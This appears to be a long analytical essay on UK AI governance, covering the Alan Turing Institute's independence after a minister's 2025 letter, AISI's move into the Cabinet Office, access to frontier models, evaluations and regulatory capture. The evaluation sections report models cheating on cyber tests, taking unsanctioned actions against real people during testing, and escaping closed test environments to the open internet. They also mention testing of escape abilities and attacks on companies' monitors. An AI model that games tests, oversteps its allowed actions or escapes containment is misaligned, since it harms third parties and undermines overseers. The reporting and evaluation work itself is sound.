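Martino Maggetti compared formal independence with practice in *De Facto Independence after Delegation* (2007), a study of a small group of West European regulators. Maggetti asked people at the agencies how often they dealt with politicians, how much politicians influenced the budget and internal organisation, and whether party loyalty affected appointments. Maggetti used the answers to score each agency's actual independence from 0 to 1, then compared this with a score for its formal independence. Maggetti found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. Some agencies with weak legal protection were fairly free in practice, while some with strong protection were not. An agency's age, its membership of European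 networks of regulators, and the number of political actors able to block a change in the law helped to explain the difference.

The sample was small, and officials have a reason to describe themselves as independent. Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop later studied a larger set of regulators in *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (2013) and found that agencies with more formal independence tended to be more independent in practice. The findings are compatible, since legal protection can make independence more likely without guaranteeing it.

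### Five questions for a research body

Most of Gilardi's questions are too detailed for a charity or a ministry unit that does not regulate anyone. Five simpler ones cover what matters most: who appoints the head, who controls the budget, who sets the agenda, who clears publications, and who can close the body. The formal answers are usually in a founding document or a grant letter, but what happens in practice may be different.

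Appointments matter because a head who already shares the minister's aims needs no instructions. The length of a body's funding can be as important as the amount, since a minister can do little about a five-year grant in its second year except raise the question of renewal. Testers who need a minister's clearance to publish can do honest work that nobody ever sees. Even if a minister never uses the power to close a body, staff who know it exists may avoid giving offence.

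### The Turing on paper

The Alan Turing Institute has strong formal protection from ministers. It is a company limited by guarantee, which has members instead of shareholders. Its six members are the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford and Warwick, University College London, and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which is part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI).

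According to the Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025), each founding member may have one trustee on the board. There must be at least as many independent trustees as members' trustees, and one of the independent trustees chairs the board and has a casting vote. The board appoints the chief executive, approves the budget and sets the strategy. In 2025 EPSRC's Kedar Pandya attended board meetings only as an adviser. Ministers have no formal role in any of this. The Charity Commission's register entry, *Trustees THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE*, describes trustees as controlling a charity on behalf of its beneficiaries, and the Institute's charitable object is to further education in the data sciences for the public benefit.

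The Turing's funding is less reassuring. In 2024, EPSRC awarded it a core grant of £100 million. According to the accounts, the grant covers five years, from April 2024 to March 2029, starting at £18 million a year and rising by £1 million each year to £22 million. The BBC's *UK's Turing AI Institute responds to staff anger about defence focus* says the institute "receives £100m from the government", which sounds like a yearly sum, but the Turing's entire income in 2024–25 was £49 million.

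The core grant provided about 36 percent of that income, but the state's share was much larger. Research councils paid £22.7 million in total. A subsidiary received another £14.4 million from a defence and security partnership, and most of that presumably also came from public bodies. Together these sources supplied about three quarters of the institute's income. At the end of March 2025 the Turing had free reserves of £11.1 million, which it estimated would cover about seven months of operating costs.

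### Pressure before the minister's letter

EPSRC had already used its funding to change the Turing. According to Research Live (2024), a review published in April 2024 concluded that further core funding should depend on a revised governance structure, a clearer account of the institute's new "Turing 2.0" strategy, a plan for carrying it out and a five-year financial plan. In its response, EPSRC (2024) praised the institute's "excellent work" and the value of having a national institute. The Turing had revised its articles and the agreement among its members in February 2024.

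The Alan Turing Institute then cut its research programme sharply. At the end of 2024, 93 employees signed a letter saying they had no confidence in its leadership, according to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*. In April 2025 Mark Girolami, the chief scientist, said only 22 of 104 projects would continue.

The Alan Turing Institute closed, completed or spun out 78 projects because its board and EPSRC wanted fewer and larger ones. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* attributes the transformation in which they ended to a letter from the technology secretary. But the annual report dates the decisions to the financial year that ended in March 2025, before the letter was sent, and Girolami's interview also came before the letter.

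Ministers may have been exerting informal pressure for longer. In slides for a ten-year retrospective, published by the University of Cambridge (2025), an early member of the Turing's programme committee complained of "noisy side channels from government undermining research independence". This is one insider's opinion in a bullet point, but it suggests the letter was unusual mainly because it was public.

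### The letter of July 2025

In early July 2025, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote to Douglas Gurr, chair of the Alan Turing Institute, asking the institute to prioritise defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities" (roughly, AI that Britain can build and control for itself). Villegas (2025), in *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence*, quotes Kyle as acknowledging that the institute was independent but arguing that its reliance on public funding made value for money imperative. Kyle also wanted an executive team with a background suited to the new work, and wrote that the institute's other activities "would need to be reoriented", according to Computer Weekly.

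Kyle did not threaten to stop the Turing's existing grant. He said the institute "should continue to receive the funding needed" for its reforms. The government would also maintain its defence and security research funding for three years, place more defence staff in the institute and give it new research problems. But further investment would depend on the institute delivering Kyle's vision, the BBC reported, and the government might review the longer-term funding in 2026.

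The letter also made two demands that were awkward to combine. Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute* (2025) reports that Kyle wanted the reforms to reduce the Turing's dependence on government money from 2026–27. He also asked it to concentrate on a field in which the government is the main customer. Defence companies can pay for research too, but health charities and environmental funders would have less reason to support the narrower institute.

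Kyle had no legal power to order any of this. An opinion piece in UnHerd pointed out that ministers do not choose the Turing's chair or chief executive and have no role in its strategy. It also argued that the law on research funding prevents ministers from interfering in UKRI's funding decisions once they have approved its strategy. This probably overstates the protection, because the Higher Education and Research Act 2017 lets the secretary of state direct UKRI on how it allocates public money. In doing so, the secretary of state must have regard to the Haldane principle, which holds that decisions on individual research proposals should follow expert evaluation. A minister could therefore cause problems for an institute without personally cancelling its grant.

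Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025) reports that the Turing's leaders published a reply on 15 August agreeing to "step up" defence and security work, although the UnHerd piece had predicted that they would ignore the letter and wait for political interest to fade. They set up a working group with government officials and promised closer relations with the defence community at board level. Gurr wrote, however, that defence should not be the institute's "sole focus", and in the reply the leaders promised to continue work on health and the environment where it served the government's missions and the interests of private and philanthropic funders.

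### The staff complaint and the resignation

A few days before the reply, employees had filed a whistleblowing complaint with the Charity Commission, the regulator for charities in England and Wales. They warned that the institute might collapse, alleging that Kyle had threatened its funding. They also described an internal culture of retaliation and, according to The Stack, alleged that the trustees had failed to give direction or ensure accountability. About 50 of the Turing's more than 400 employees had recently learned that they might lose their jobs.

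The BBC noted that the whistleblowers and Kyle both wanted new leaders, so this was not a united institute resisting a minister. They agreed that the management had serious problems, but they wanted very different things from its successor.

UKRI had earlier passed an anonymous complaint to the Turing's own whistleblowing team, on the grounds that the institute was a separate legal entity. The Turing told Civil Society that an independent investigation had found no concerns. In *Alan Turing Institute*, a ministerial answer to the House of Lords on 16 September, Vallance (2025) defended UKRI's approach, saying the Turing was "an independent organisation" responsible for complaints about itself. Two days later, in reply to another question, Vallance wrote that the government was working with UKRI and the institute to deliver the secretary of state's vision. The answers do not strictly contradict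 each other, since a funder can ask for a new strategy without taking over personnel disputes, but they gave ministers a say in the institute's direction while leaving the institute to deal with the consequences.

By then Jean Innes, chief executive since 2023, had announced her resignation, which the accounts date to 27 August and the institute made public on 4 September. Innes said that her work on the new strategy was concluding and that it was the right time for new leadership. The timing suggests a link with Kyle's demand for a different executive team, but the staff revolt had started earlier and might have ended her tenure anyway.

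Liz Kendall replaced Kyle as technology secretary in a reshuffle that September, but the government did not withdraw his demands. In Times Higher Education's *UK's AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025), staff describe a meeting at which the Turing's leaders first suggested that health and environmental work could continue with non-government money, then said the institute had to focus on the government's priorities. The leaders allegedly added that ministers were not interested in digital society and policy. If this account is accurate, the leaders were choosing at least some of the institute's subjects according to what the government wanted.

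The board also commissioned Blythe Crawford, a former Royal Air Force commodore, to advise on how the Turing could support the government's defence and security ambitions. The new science programme included a mission to protect power grids, transport and other critical infrastructure from cyberattacks.

### What the charity regulator could do

The Charity Commission had opened a regulatory compliance case by early September, according to Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025). In March 2026 it issued guidance to the trustees. This is a mild intervention, as the Commission can also issue official warnings, open statutory inquiries and, after serious misconduct, remove trustees.

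*The Independence of Charities from the State*, general guidance from the commission that long predates this dispute, explains that under charity law a charity must exist to carry out its own purposes and cannot exist simply to implement a government's policies or directions. A charity may still do work that a government wants and pays for, as long as its trustees decide the work advances the charity's purposes.

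Defence research can pass that test, because it can advance knowledge of data science as much as medical research does. The result therefore depends on the trustees' reasons. A board acts properly if it concludes that defence is the best use of its expertise, and perhaps also if it concludes that it must accept an unwelcome condition or lose the institute. A board that follows a minister because it thinks it has no choice has a problem, but its minutes may look much the same. The regulator can enforce the trustees' duties, but it cannot replace the money an institute may lose by refusing its funder.

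### UKRI's review and the new direction

UKRI published the outcome of its own review on 2 April 2026. Kyle's letter was not the only reason for the review, since the terms of the core grant already called for one midway through the five years. According to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, the panel found strong foundations and "clear evidence of scientific excellence", but judged overall strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". The headline of UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute deemed ‘unsatisfactory’ in review* (2026) is harsher than these findings support.

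The panel made five main recommendations:

- a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core
- stronger and more transparent governance and priority-setting
- the return of external scientific advice and scrutiny
- closer engagement with important stakeholders, including places on the board
- a value-for-money framework agreed with EPSRC

The first recommendation is close to what Kyle had asked for nine months earlier. The places on the board could weaken the Turing's formal independence if they go to government departments or defence bodies, and the value-for-money framework would let EPSRC regularly check the institute's choices.

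External scientific scrutiny could strengthen a board's independence from ministers. Outside scientists can tell a board that a project is weak even if a minister likes it, and their support can help trustees defend a good project that nobody in government wants. UKRI wrote of "reinstating" this scrutiny, so the Turing had evidently let some earlier arrangement lapse. That left its trustees with less outside support just when they had to justify their research to a minister. The lapse also supports UKRI's view that something had gone wrong inside the institute, because the need for independence from politicians doesn't justify avoiding review by other researchers.

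UKRI agreed to help the Alan Turing Institute's incoming chief executive produce a plan and success criteria by September 2026, which independent assessors would then examine. On 30 November, Times Higher Education reported that an academic review had found "positive progress" and judged the institute to be on the right trajectory (*Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’*, 2026). Given the timing, this was probably the promised assessment, although the newspaper called it a midterm review.

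The new chief executive is George Williamson, who previously ran the government unit that builds equipment for Britain's intelligence agencies. The board was formally free to appoint anyone, but Williamson's background closely matched the one Kyle had described. In October 2026 Williamson said the main focus would be "national resilience", from protecting critical systems to detecting disinformation backed by foreign states.

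Williamson also argued that Britain should not depend entirely on AI that others could switch off. Stan (2026), in *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off*, links this warning to Washington's decision in June to temporarily block foreign access to Anthropic's top models. Williamson accepted that the Turing could not match large AI companies' budgets, but thought it could build smaller, nationally owned models for start-ups. The Alan Turing Institute soon advertised a job for this work, *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, on 23 October. The job is permanent and pays £96,000 to £115,000 a year.

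### Reform or a change of purpose?

Ministers and UKRI describe all this as repairing a publicly funded institute that lacked focus and gave poor value for money. A government spokesperson told Times Higher Education that because the Turing relied heavily on public funding, it was fair for the government to have "some kind of input on its future". There is good evidence that the institute needed reform. EPSRC had asked for changes to its governance and strategy before Labour took office in July 2024, and many employees had no confidence in the leadership. Innes wrote in the annual report that the main lesson of the Turing's first ten years was the need to focus.

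Critics believe the government used its funding to change the charity's purpose. Timothy Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who co-chairs a parliamentary group on AI, called an almost exclusive focus on defence "a perversion" of the Turing's original mission. He said the government was using defence research, which he did not oppose in itself, as cover for institutional failure, and that the country also needed a body that could give dispassionate advice on the ethics and regulation of AI. A staff member told the newspaper that a single focus was too narrow for a national institute because AI was useful in so many fields.

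The decision to narrow the Turing's research came before the decision to prioritise defence, and the dispute is easier to judge if the two are kept separate. The Turing had dropped most of its projects before Kyle wrote, for reasons that its funder and its own board accepted. When the government announced the grant in 2024, UKRI's *£100 million investment in The Alan Turing Institute announced* listed health, environment and sustainability, and defence and security as areas of work, without ranking them. Kyle put defence first in July 2025, and UKRI's panel made security and defence part of the core mission the following April.

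On this evidence, ministers are right that the Turing needed reform, but as critics argue, that did not settle which subject should come first. A narrower institute could have specialised in health rather than defence. Critics go too far if they mean that the government rewrote the charity's purpose. The purpose in its articles is broad enough to include defence, and defence and security work already brought in more than a quarter of the Turing's income. The government changed the priorities within that purpose, and the trustees agreed.

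The trustees may have agreed sincerely. Britain had just promised its NATO allies a large increase in defence spending, and a national institute could reasonably conclude that it should prioritise defence too. The possibility of sincere agreement makes actual independence hard to measure. But the letter, the possible funding review and the speed of the reply make it unlikely that the trustees would have put defence first at that time if nobody had asked.

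### AISI moves without being asked

Moving AISI a year later was much simpler because there were no trustees to persuade and no members' agreement to change. In the reorganisation that abolished DSIT, the UK government moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, together with responsibility for AI strategy and for AI adoption in the public sector. The government's fact sheet covers the institute's transfer in part of a sentence.

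The move did not change AISI's formal independence, which was already close to zero because ministers had always been able to set its priorities directly. A government letter about its remit, deposited in the UK Parliament, describes research with the Home Office on crime and close work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory on AI abilities that have both civilian and military uses. Kyle had to ask the Turing's chair for a similar shift towards security, whereas ministers could make that change at AISI themselves.

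The practical effects are less clear. AISI is now closer to the prime minister, which may help its warnings reach someone who can act on them. But it also shares the centre of government with a new AI taskforce, whose job is to drive the overall strategy and use AI for growth and public services. A test result that makes a popular product look dangerous could be unwelcome there. The old department had the same conflict, since it promoted AI while housing the institute.

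In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the Institute for Government, a think tank, Dunlop argues that breaking up the department was a mistake. Dunlop writes that reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds once lost productivity is included, and that DSIT's responsibilities are now spread across three departments. The new minister for AI works across two departments, neither of which runs the Government Digital Service. In Dunlop's account, the danger for AISI is distraction and confusion rather than political interference. Science and innovation policy went to the business department, so AISI and the Turing's main funder no longer share a parent ministry.

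### Answering the questions for both bodies

| Question | Alan Turing Institute | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the head? | The trustees, though Kyle asked for a team with a different background | The government, under civil service rules for its officials |
| Who controls the budget? | The trustees approve it, but the state supplies about three quarters of the income | Ministers, within the government's spending plans |
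| Who sets the agenda? | The trustees on paper; since 2025, the government and UKRI have strongly influenced it | Ministers set the mandate, and staff choose most of the tests and methods |
| Who clears publications? | The institute, though defence partners can probably restrict work that uses their data | The institute in everyday practice, but ministers could hold a report back |
| Who can close it? | Its members, though losing public funding could have the same result | The prime minister, without an act of Parliament |

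The Turing's formal rules make it the more independent body on every question. In practice its advantage is smaller, especially on the budget and the agenda. Averaging the answers into an index would hide this, because the Turing's strong rules on appointments did little to offset its dependence on public money.

The charity's legal form still gave it some protection. Kyle had to make his case in a letter that soon became public, and the trustees could negotiate over the response. Peers asked questions in Parliament, staff could complain to an outside regulator, and some research on health and the environment survived the first round. About fifteen months passed between Kyle's letter and Williamson's announcement of the new focus. A minister could redirect a government unit much faster, and the public might never learn that anyone had objected.

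During that delay, the Turing lost staff and argued about its future. A unit with a clear instruction from a minister might have avoided much of this. A government unit can also have considerable freedom in its daily work. AISI's budget is larger than the Turing's total income, and few ministers could tell its specialists how to test a model even if they wanted to. As long as ministers want honest test results, AISI may work with less interference than a charity waiting for its next grant.

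But this freedom depends on ministers' goodwill, and AISI has had no public dispute with its own government comparable to the Turing's, so its independence is mostly unknown. The statute ministers have promised could give AISI a firmer legal position, depending on what it contains. The Turing already has that legal position but lacks the money to make full use of it. Kyle's request that the Turing depend less on government funding may be the part of his letter that most helps its independence, because with more income of its own it could more easily refuse what the next minister asks.

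## Expertise and access to AI models

Ministers give AISI's testers wide discretion partly because the testers have expertise that ministers lack. But saying that a body "has the expertise" to judge AI models may mean that its staff understand the science, that it has the people, test environments and computing power to examine a model properly, or that developers give it access to the model.

A research body can understand the science very well and still have no access to AI models. Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most cited computer scientists, holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, but companies do not have to show chairholders their unreleased models. Official status does not guarantee access either. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, negotiated for months before it could start testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September 2026. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA could not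 test, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

| Part of expertise | What it takes | What a body can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge | Researchers who understand how models learn and fail | Run tests that others designed, at the risk of misreading the results |
| Testing capacity | Engineers, secure test environments, computing power | Publish research, advise, review other people's tests |
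| Access | The developer's permission, unless the model is public | Test older or public models, usually with the developer's safeguards on |

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a partial substitute for access to closed models. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) found that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to *Updates on AISI's work*, a list of its publications. An academic studying how models behave can probably accept that delay, but a government that wants a warning before a product goes on sale cannot. Open models also do not show how well a company has protected its closed ones.

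In the earlier formula for delegation, access to AI models helps keep the body's error, s, below the minister's error, v. Excellent scientists without that access may not know much more about a model's dangers than the minister does.

### Hiring researchers into government

When the technology investor Ian Hogarth arrived in June 2023 to lead the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute (AISI), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had one AI researcher. In May 2024, Hogarth wrote in AISI's *Fourth progress report* that it had more than 30 technical researchers, 23 of whom had joined between October and early February. DSIT's latest annual report put the technical staff at over a hundred.

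Hogarth hired senior people early, which probably made everyone else easier to recruit. The research directors included Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the Oxford professors Chris Summerfield and Yarin Gal. Jade Leung came from OpenAI in October 2023 and was chief technology officer by May 2024. AISI announced an office in San Francisco, close to the companies and the people it wanted to hire.

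Pay was an obvious obstacle, because an experienced researcher can earn several times as much at a leading AI company as AISI offered. In job advertisements from 2024 and 2025, AISI offered researchers and engineers between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, depending on seniority, which is very good pay for a civil servant. This consisted of an ordinary civil service salary and a "technical talent allowance", which at the top of the scale was worth more than the salary. The maximum was just under £150,000, the level at which the Treasury then had to approve a public salary, so AISI could probably hire at that rate without seeking permission each time.

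The AI Security Institute (AISI) advertises substantial computing resources and "priority access to top models" on its recruitment page. For a researcher outside the AI companies, the chance to examine an unreleased model may be worth a lower salary. Losing access would therefore damage AISI's recruitment as well as its tests.

An institute built this way depends on a few people. Leung stepped down as full-time chief technology officer at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became vice-chair. The Cabinet Office credited Leung with a leading role in establishing the institute and building its research capability, and people with that experience are hard to recruit.

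AISI's budget is fixed at £60 million a year until 2029/30, so inflation will gradually reduce how much AISI can spend in real terms, including on salaries.

### What happens in an evaluation

Developers decide whether and when to hand over a model for evaluation before release. OpenAI let AISI test a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, its strongest public model, with the cyber safeguards switched off. Testers want this because they can't learn from a refusal whether the model could have done the task. AISI also gets access to some of the companies' own defences, and by July 2026 its staff had attacked the internal monitors that frontier companies use to watch their models' behaviour.

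AISI's testers work on six areas, which the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* sets out:

- hacking and other cyber skills
- chemistry and biology
- the ability to carry out long technical tasks alone
- abilities that could help a model escape human control
- the strength of the developer's safeguards
- effects on society, such as political persuasion and emotional dependence

The simplest tests of a model are large sets of questions that software marks automatically. In harder tests, the model writes a long laboratory protocol or acts as an agent, using tools to pursue a goal over many steps. Specialists also try to break the safeguards by hand, and some studies compare people who have a model's help with people who don't. Automated tests are better suited to a short period before release, because a study with human volunteers takes much longer to organise.

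Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the main tests of the model's hacking ability ran from 10 to 13 November 2026. OpenAI launched the model about a week later and gave it a cyber rating of "Critical", the highest in the company's safety framework. AISI published its results on 1 December, so for roughly two weeks after the launch the public had the company's rating but not the government's evidence for it.

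The AI Security Institute (AISI) normally shares its results with companies and officials first. Until the end of 2025, it had shared them mainly "within government channels and with AI companies", according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It now publishes many evaluations as blog posts or technical papers, along with Inspect, the open-source software it uses to run tests. It keeps the details of its most dangerous tasks secret to prevent misuse, so outsiders can check its tools and general methods but cannot repeat its most sensitive tests.

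Good access to a model doesn't guarantee an accurate evaluation. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It has also found that limiting the computing power a model may use changes how capable the model appears, so a poorly funded tester may underestimate a danger. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* emphasises that an evaluation can show that a model has an ability but can't prove that the ability is absent.

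Testing can also be dangerous. On 4 August 2026 AISI disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests, and said it was changing its protocols (MLex, *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts*, 2026). AISI had the scientists and the models but lacked a secure enough testing environment. More money might not have prevented this. Anthropic is far richer, and the following month it published a review of four incidents in which its models had reached the open internet from supposedly closed tests.

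### Two years of results

AISI published the *Frontier AI Trends Report* on 18 December 2025. *AI Security Institute* (2025), a UK government factsheet, calls it the institute's first public overview of how the most advanced systems are developing. The report covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. AISI's researchers normally ran each task ten times per model and plotted the best performance so far.

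| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks for someone with under a year's experience | Under 9% success (late 2023) | 50% (2025) |
| Software tasks that take an expert at least an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% (mid-2025) |
| Simplified tasks related to self-replication | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% (summer 2025) |
| Open-ended biology questions, compared with PhD holders | 40% below them (2022) | 60% above them (2025) |
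| Expert time needed to defeat one model's safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for another model released six months later |

The biology figures are easy to misread because they are relative to PhD holders' scores. PhD holders scored 38 percent on these deliberately hard questions, so a model that did 60 percent better scored about 61 percent.

The researchers also compared two groups of non-experts writing a virology laboratory protocol, one with a frontier model and one with only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high in the group with a model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If a fifth of the internet group had succeeded, for example, slightly more than half of the other group would have. A protocol that is feasible on paper may still fail in a laboratory, although AISI validated selected protocols there.

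The rise from ten minutes to seven hours is a large improvement, but AISI's testers still found a way around the safeguards of every system they examined. They also found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack. They thought protection depended mostly on how much effort the company had put into it.

The report is good evidence that frontier AI was advancing quickly, but weaker evidence about typical models, because a line showing the best result so far can never fall. AISI warned that its tests leave out many factors that affect real-world harm, and that it may generally underestimate what models can do. When its staff improved the software through which one leading model used tools, the model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points.

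AISI took care not to present the findings as policy recommendations, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*.

The cyber results became outdated fastest. In late 2025, models struggled with realistic multi-stage attacks. AISI divided an attack on one simulated network into nine stages and published results for the first three. Models had low success rates on two of those three. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

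### The December 2026 network test

AISI responded by building harder networks. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, a simulated company computer system that took five months to design, build and secure. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design.

AISI had left a weakness in its earlier networks for a model to find. According to the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI planted none in the Zero Energy network. A model could therefore succeed only by finding a route the designers had not intended.

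| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost of using the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure problem, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. No human helped the models during the runs.

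The model succeeded in all twelve attempts, but its true success rate could be lower. With a true rate of 78 percent, it would still have about a one in twenty chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. Even that rate would be alarming, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, which suggests that the network was not simply easy.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three advantages the models had that an attacker might lack: their cyber safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.

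The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a success rate from tests run with the safeguards off. That was a sensible choice for measuring ability, but it means the rate does not apply to the public version, as the institute says. The result is more relevant to someone who steals the model or gets around its safeguards.

The lack of defenders probably matters more. A real company may have people watching for intruders, and a median run of fifteen hours would give them some time to react. The effect of the setup error is harder to judge. GPT-5.6 Sol probably had the same extra access, in which case the error alone can't explain the newer models' success, but it may have made their attacks faster or more reliable.

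With those qualifications, this is strong evidence of a rapid advance in ability. It is weaker evidence about how often attacks on real companies would succeed, because AISI tested three models from one developer on one network. AISI expects to test other developers' models too.

The test also needed all three parts of expertise. AISI had researchers who could interpret the results, and it added capacity by working with a private firm and another part of government. But an equally skilled university team could not have run the same experiment on the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra, because the safeguards would have been on.

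### The terms of access

AISI gets this access through separate arrangements with each company. In 2025 it described voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI and signed a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind. In May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft to test high-risk abilities and safeguards. A company with such an arrangement can still withhold its next model, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that nobody has to tell Parliament or the public when that happens.

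According to a Financial Times report summarised in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic released the model to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), although it gave comparable American organisations access. British officials reportedly feared that American companies were becoming more protectionist. Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision. The Cabinet Office said that AISI still worked closely with the company and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier.

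Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expected more decisions like Anthropic's to keep the model from AISI, and called any British strategy that relied on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious", The Next Web reports. McBride argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI had more overall capacity than its American counterpart, CAISI.

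One refusal does not establish a policy, and OpenAI gave AISI a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra in November, two months after the dispute. McBride's prediction had therefore not come true for the other main American developer. The Cabinet Office's 12 October announcement, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), also says that AISI was evaluating "the latest generation" of models after work with developers and the US government. That phrase may or may not include Mythos 5.1.

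Access to a model can now depend on the US government's permission as well as the developer's. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the defence think tank RUSI describes how the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 1 July.

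Four days after the order, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both models before release. A peer replied that Anthropic had had less than 90 minutes to comply, according to Hansard's official record, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The minister said AISI's early access had helped to identify risks in advance. However, that access did not guarantee that Britain could keep using the models.

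A paper publicised by the University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. This would help with export controls, but a promise from the US government would not by itself oblige a company to hand over an unreleased model.

### Does the work need a separate body?

Some supporters of delegation argue that only a body outside ordinary civil service practice can do this work, because civil service pay scales are too low for leading AI researchers and formal recruitment can take so long that good candidates go elsewhere. AISI's history supports the claims about pay and recruitment. The institute had to add a large allowance to normal salaries, and Hogarth, who called it "a startup inside the government", alluded to the bureaucracy its founders had to overcome.

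AISI has always been part of a ministry. Its record suggests that the work needs flexible pay and fast hiring, which a government can allow without creating a separate legal body. Legal separation also does not guarantee good pay, because a charity that is free to pay more may not have the money. The Alan Turing Institute, a charity, does not have to follow civil service pay scales, but its language-modelling post paid at most £115,000, well below the top of AISI's earlier scale.

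CAISI is also inside government but has a much smaller budget. The two institutes have similar legal positions, so the difference in capacity that Brundage described is more likely due to money than to legal status.

Being inside government has helped AISI in other ways. The NCSC reviewed Zero Energy, for example, and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, joined AISI's advisory board in its first year. The companies originally promised a prime minister that they would provide access. An independent charity could work with the same people, but would probably have found that promise harder to get.

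The best argument for separation is that AISI's special arrangements may not last. A future minister or Treasury official could decide that its staff should be paid like other civil servants. A separate employer with secure funding would be better protected from such a decision, although the Turing's experience shows how much this depends on the funding. AISI is also a single case. It had strong political support from the beginning, and a unit with less support might not have obtained the same exceptions.

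Neither arrangement would close the gap with the companies. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, spent more than $90 billion on capital investment in 2025, mostly on servers and data centres, which is about a thousand times AISI's budget for 2025/26. The comparison exaggerates the problem, because a tester does not have to build the model or serve millions of customers. At the median costs, all 23 successful runs on Zero Energy would together have cost less than $7,000 in model use.

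The five months of specialist work were much harder to replace. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the network to remain unbeaten "for a lot longer", but two models beat it the first time AISI tested them. AISI must now build harder tests on a budget that is flat in cash terms, while the companies can keep increasing their spending on the models. A larger budget would let AISI hire more people to build those tests, but it would not oblige a company to supply its next model.

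## Capture by the AI industry

AISI's testers need a developer's consent to examine an unreleased model, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies whose products they judge. Critics worry that this could lead to capture, in which a public body's work gradually shifts from serving the public interest to serving the interests of the industry it deals with. Accusing a body of capture whenever its work suits a company is much easier than proving it.

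### Stigler's argument and a stricter test

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler made the classic argument that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Governments can hand out money, keep competitors out of a market and hold prices up. A few firms can gain a lot from these powers while each voter loses only a little, so the firms organise and most voters never notice. People now closely associate the article with "regulatory capture", but Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that it never uses the phrase.

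Stigler focused mainly on firms that want rules strict enough to hurt their rivals. Other firms want weak rules or none. AISI makes no rules, but a company could still gain if the institute overlooked a danger, delayed an awkward report, studied only the risks the company liked to discuss, or seemed to officially approve a product.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, and David Moss of Harvard Business School thought most accusations of capture lacked a proper causal argument, and they proposed a stricter definition in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Under this definition, an accuser has to say what the public interest required, show that regulation consistently or repeatedly moved away from it in the industry's favour, and show that the industry caused this by its own "intent and action". New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes the definition in full.

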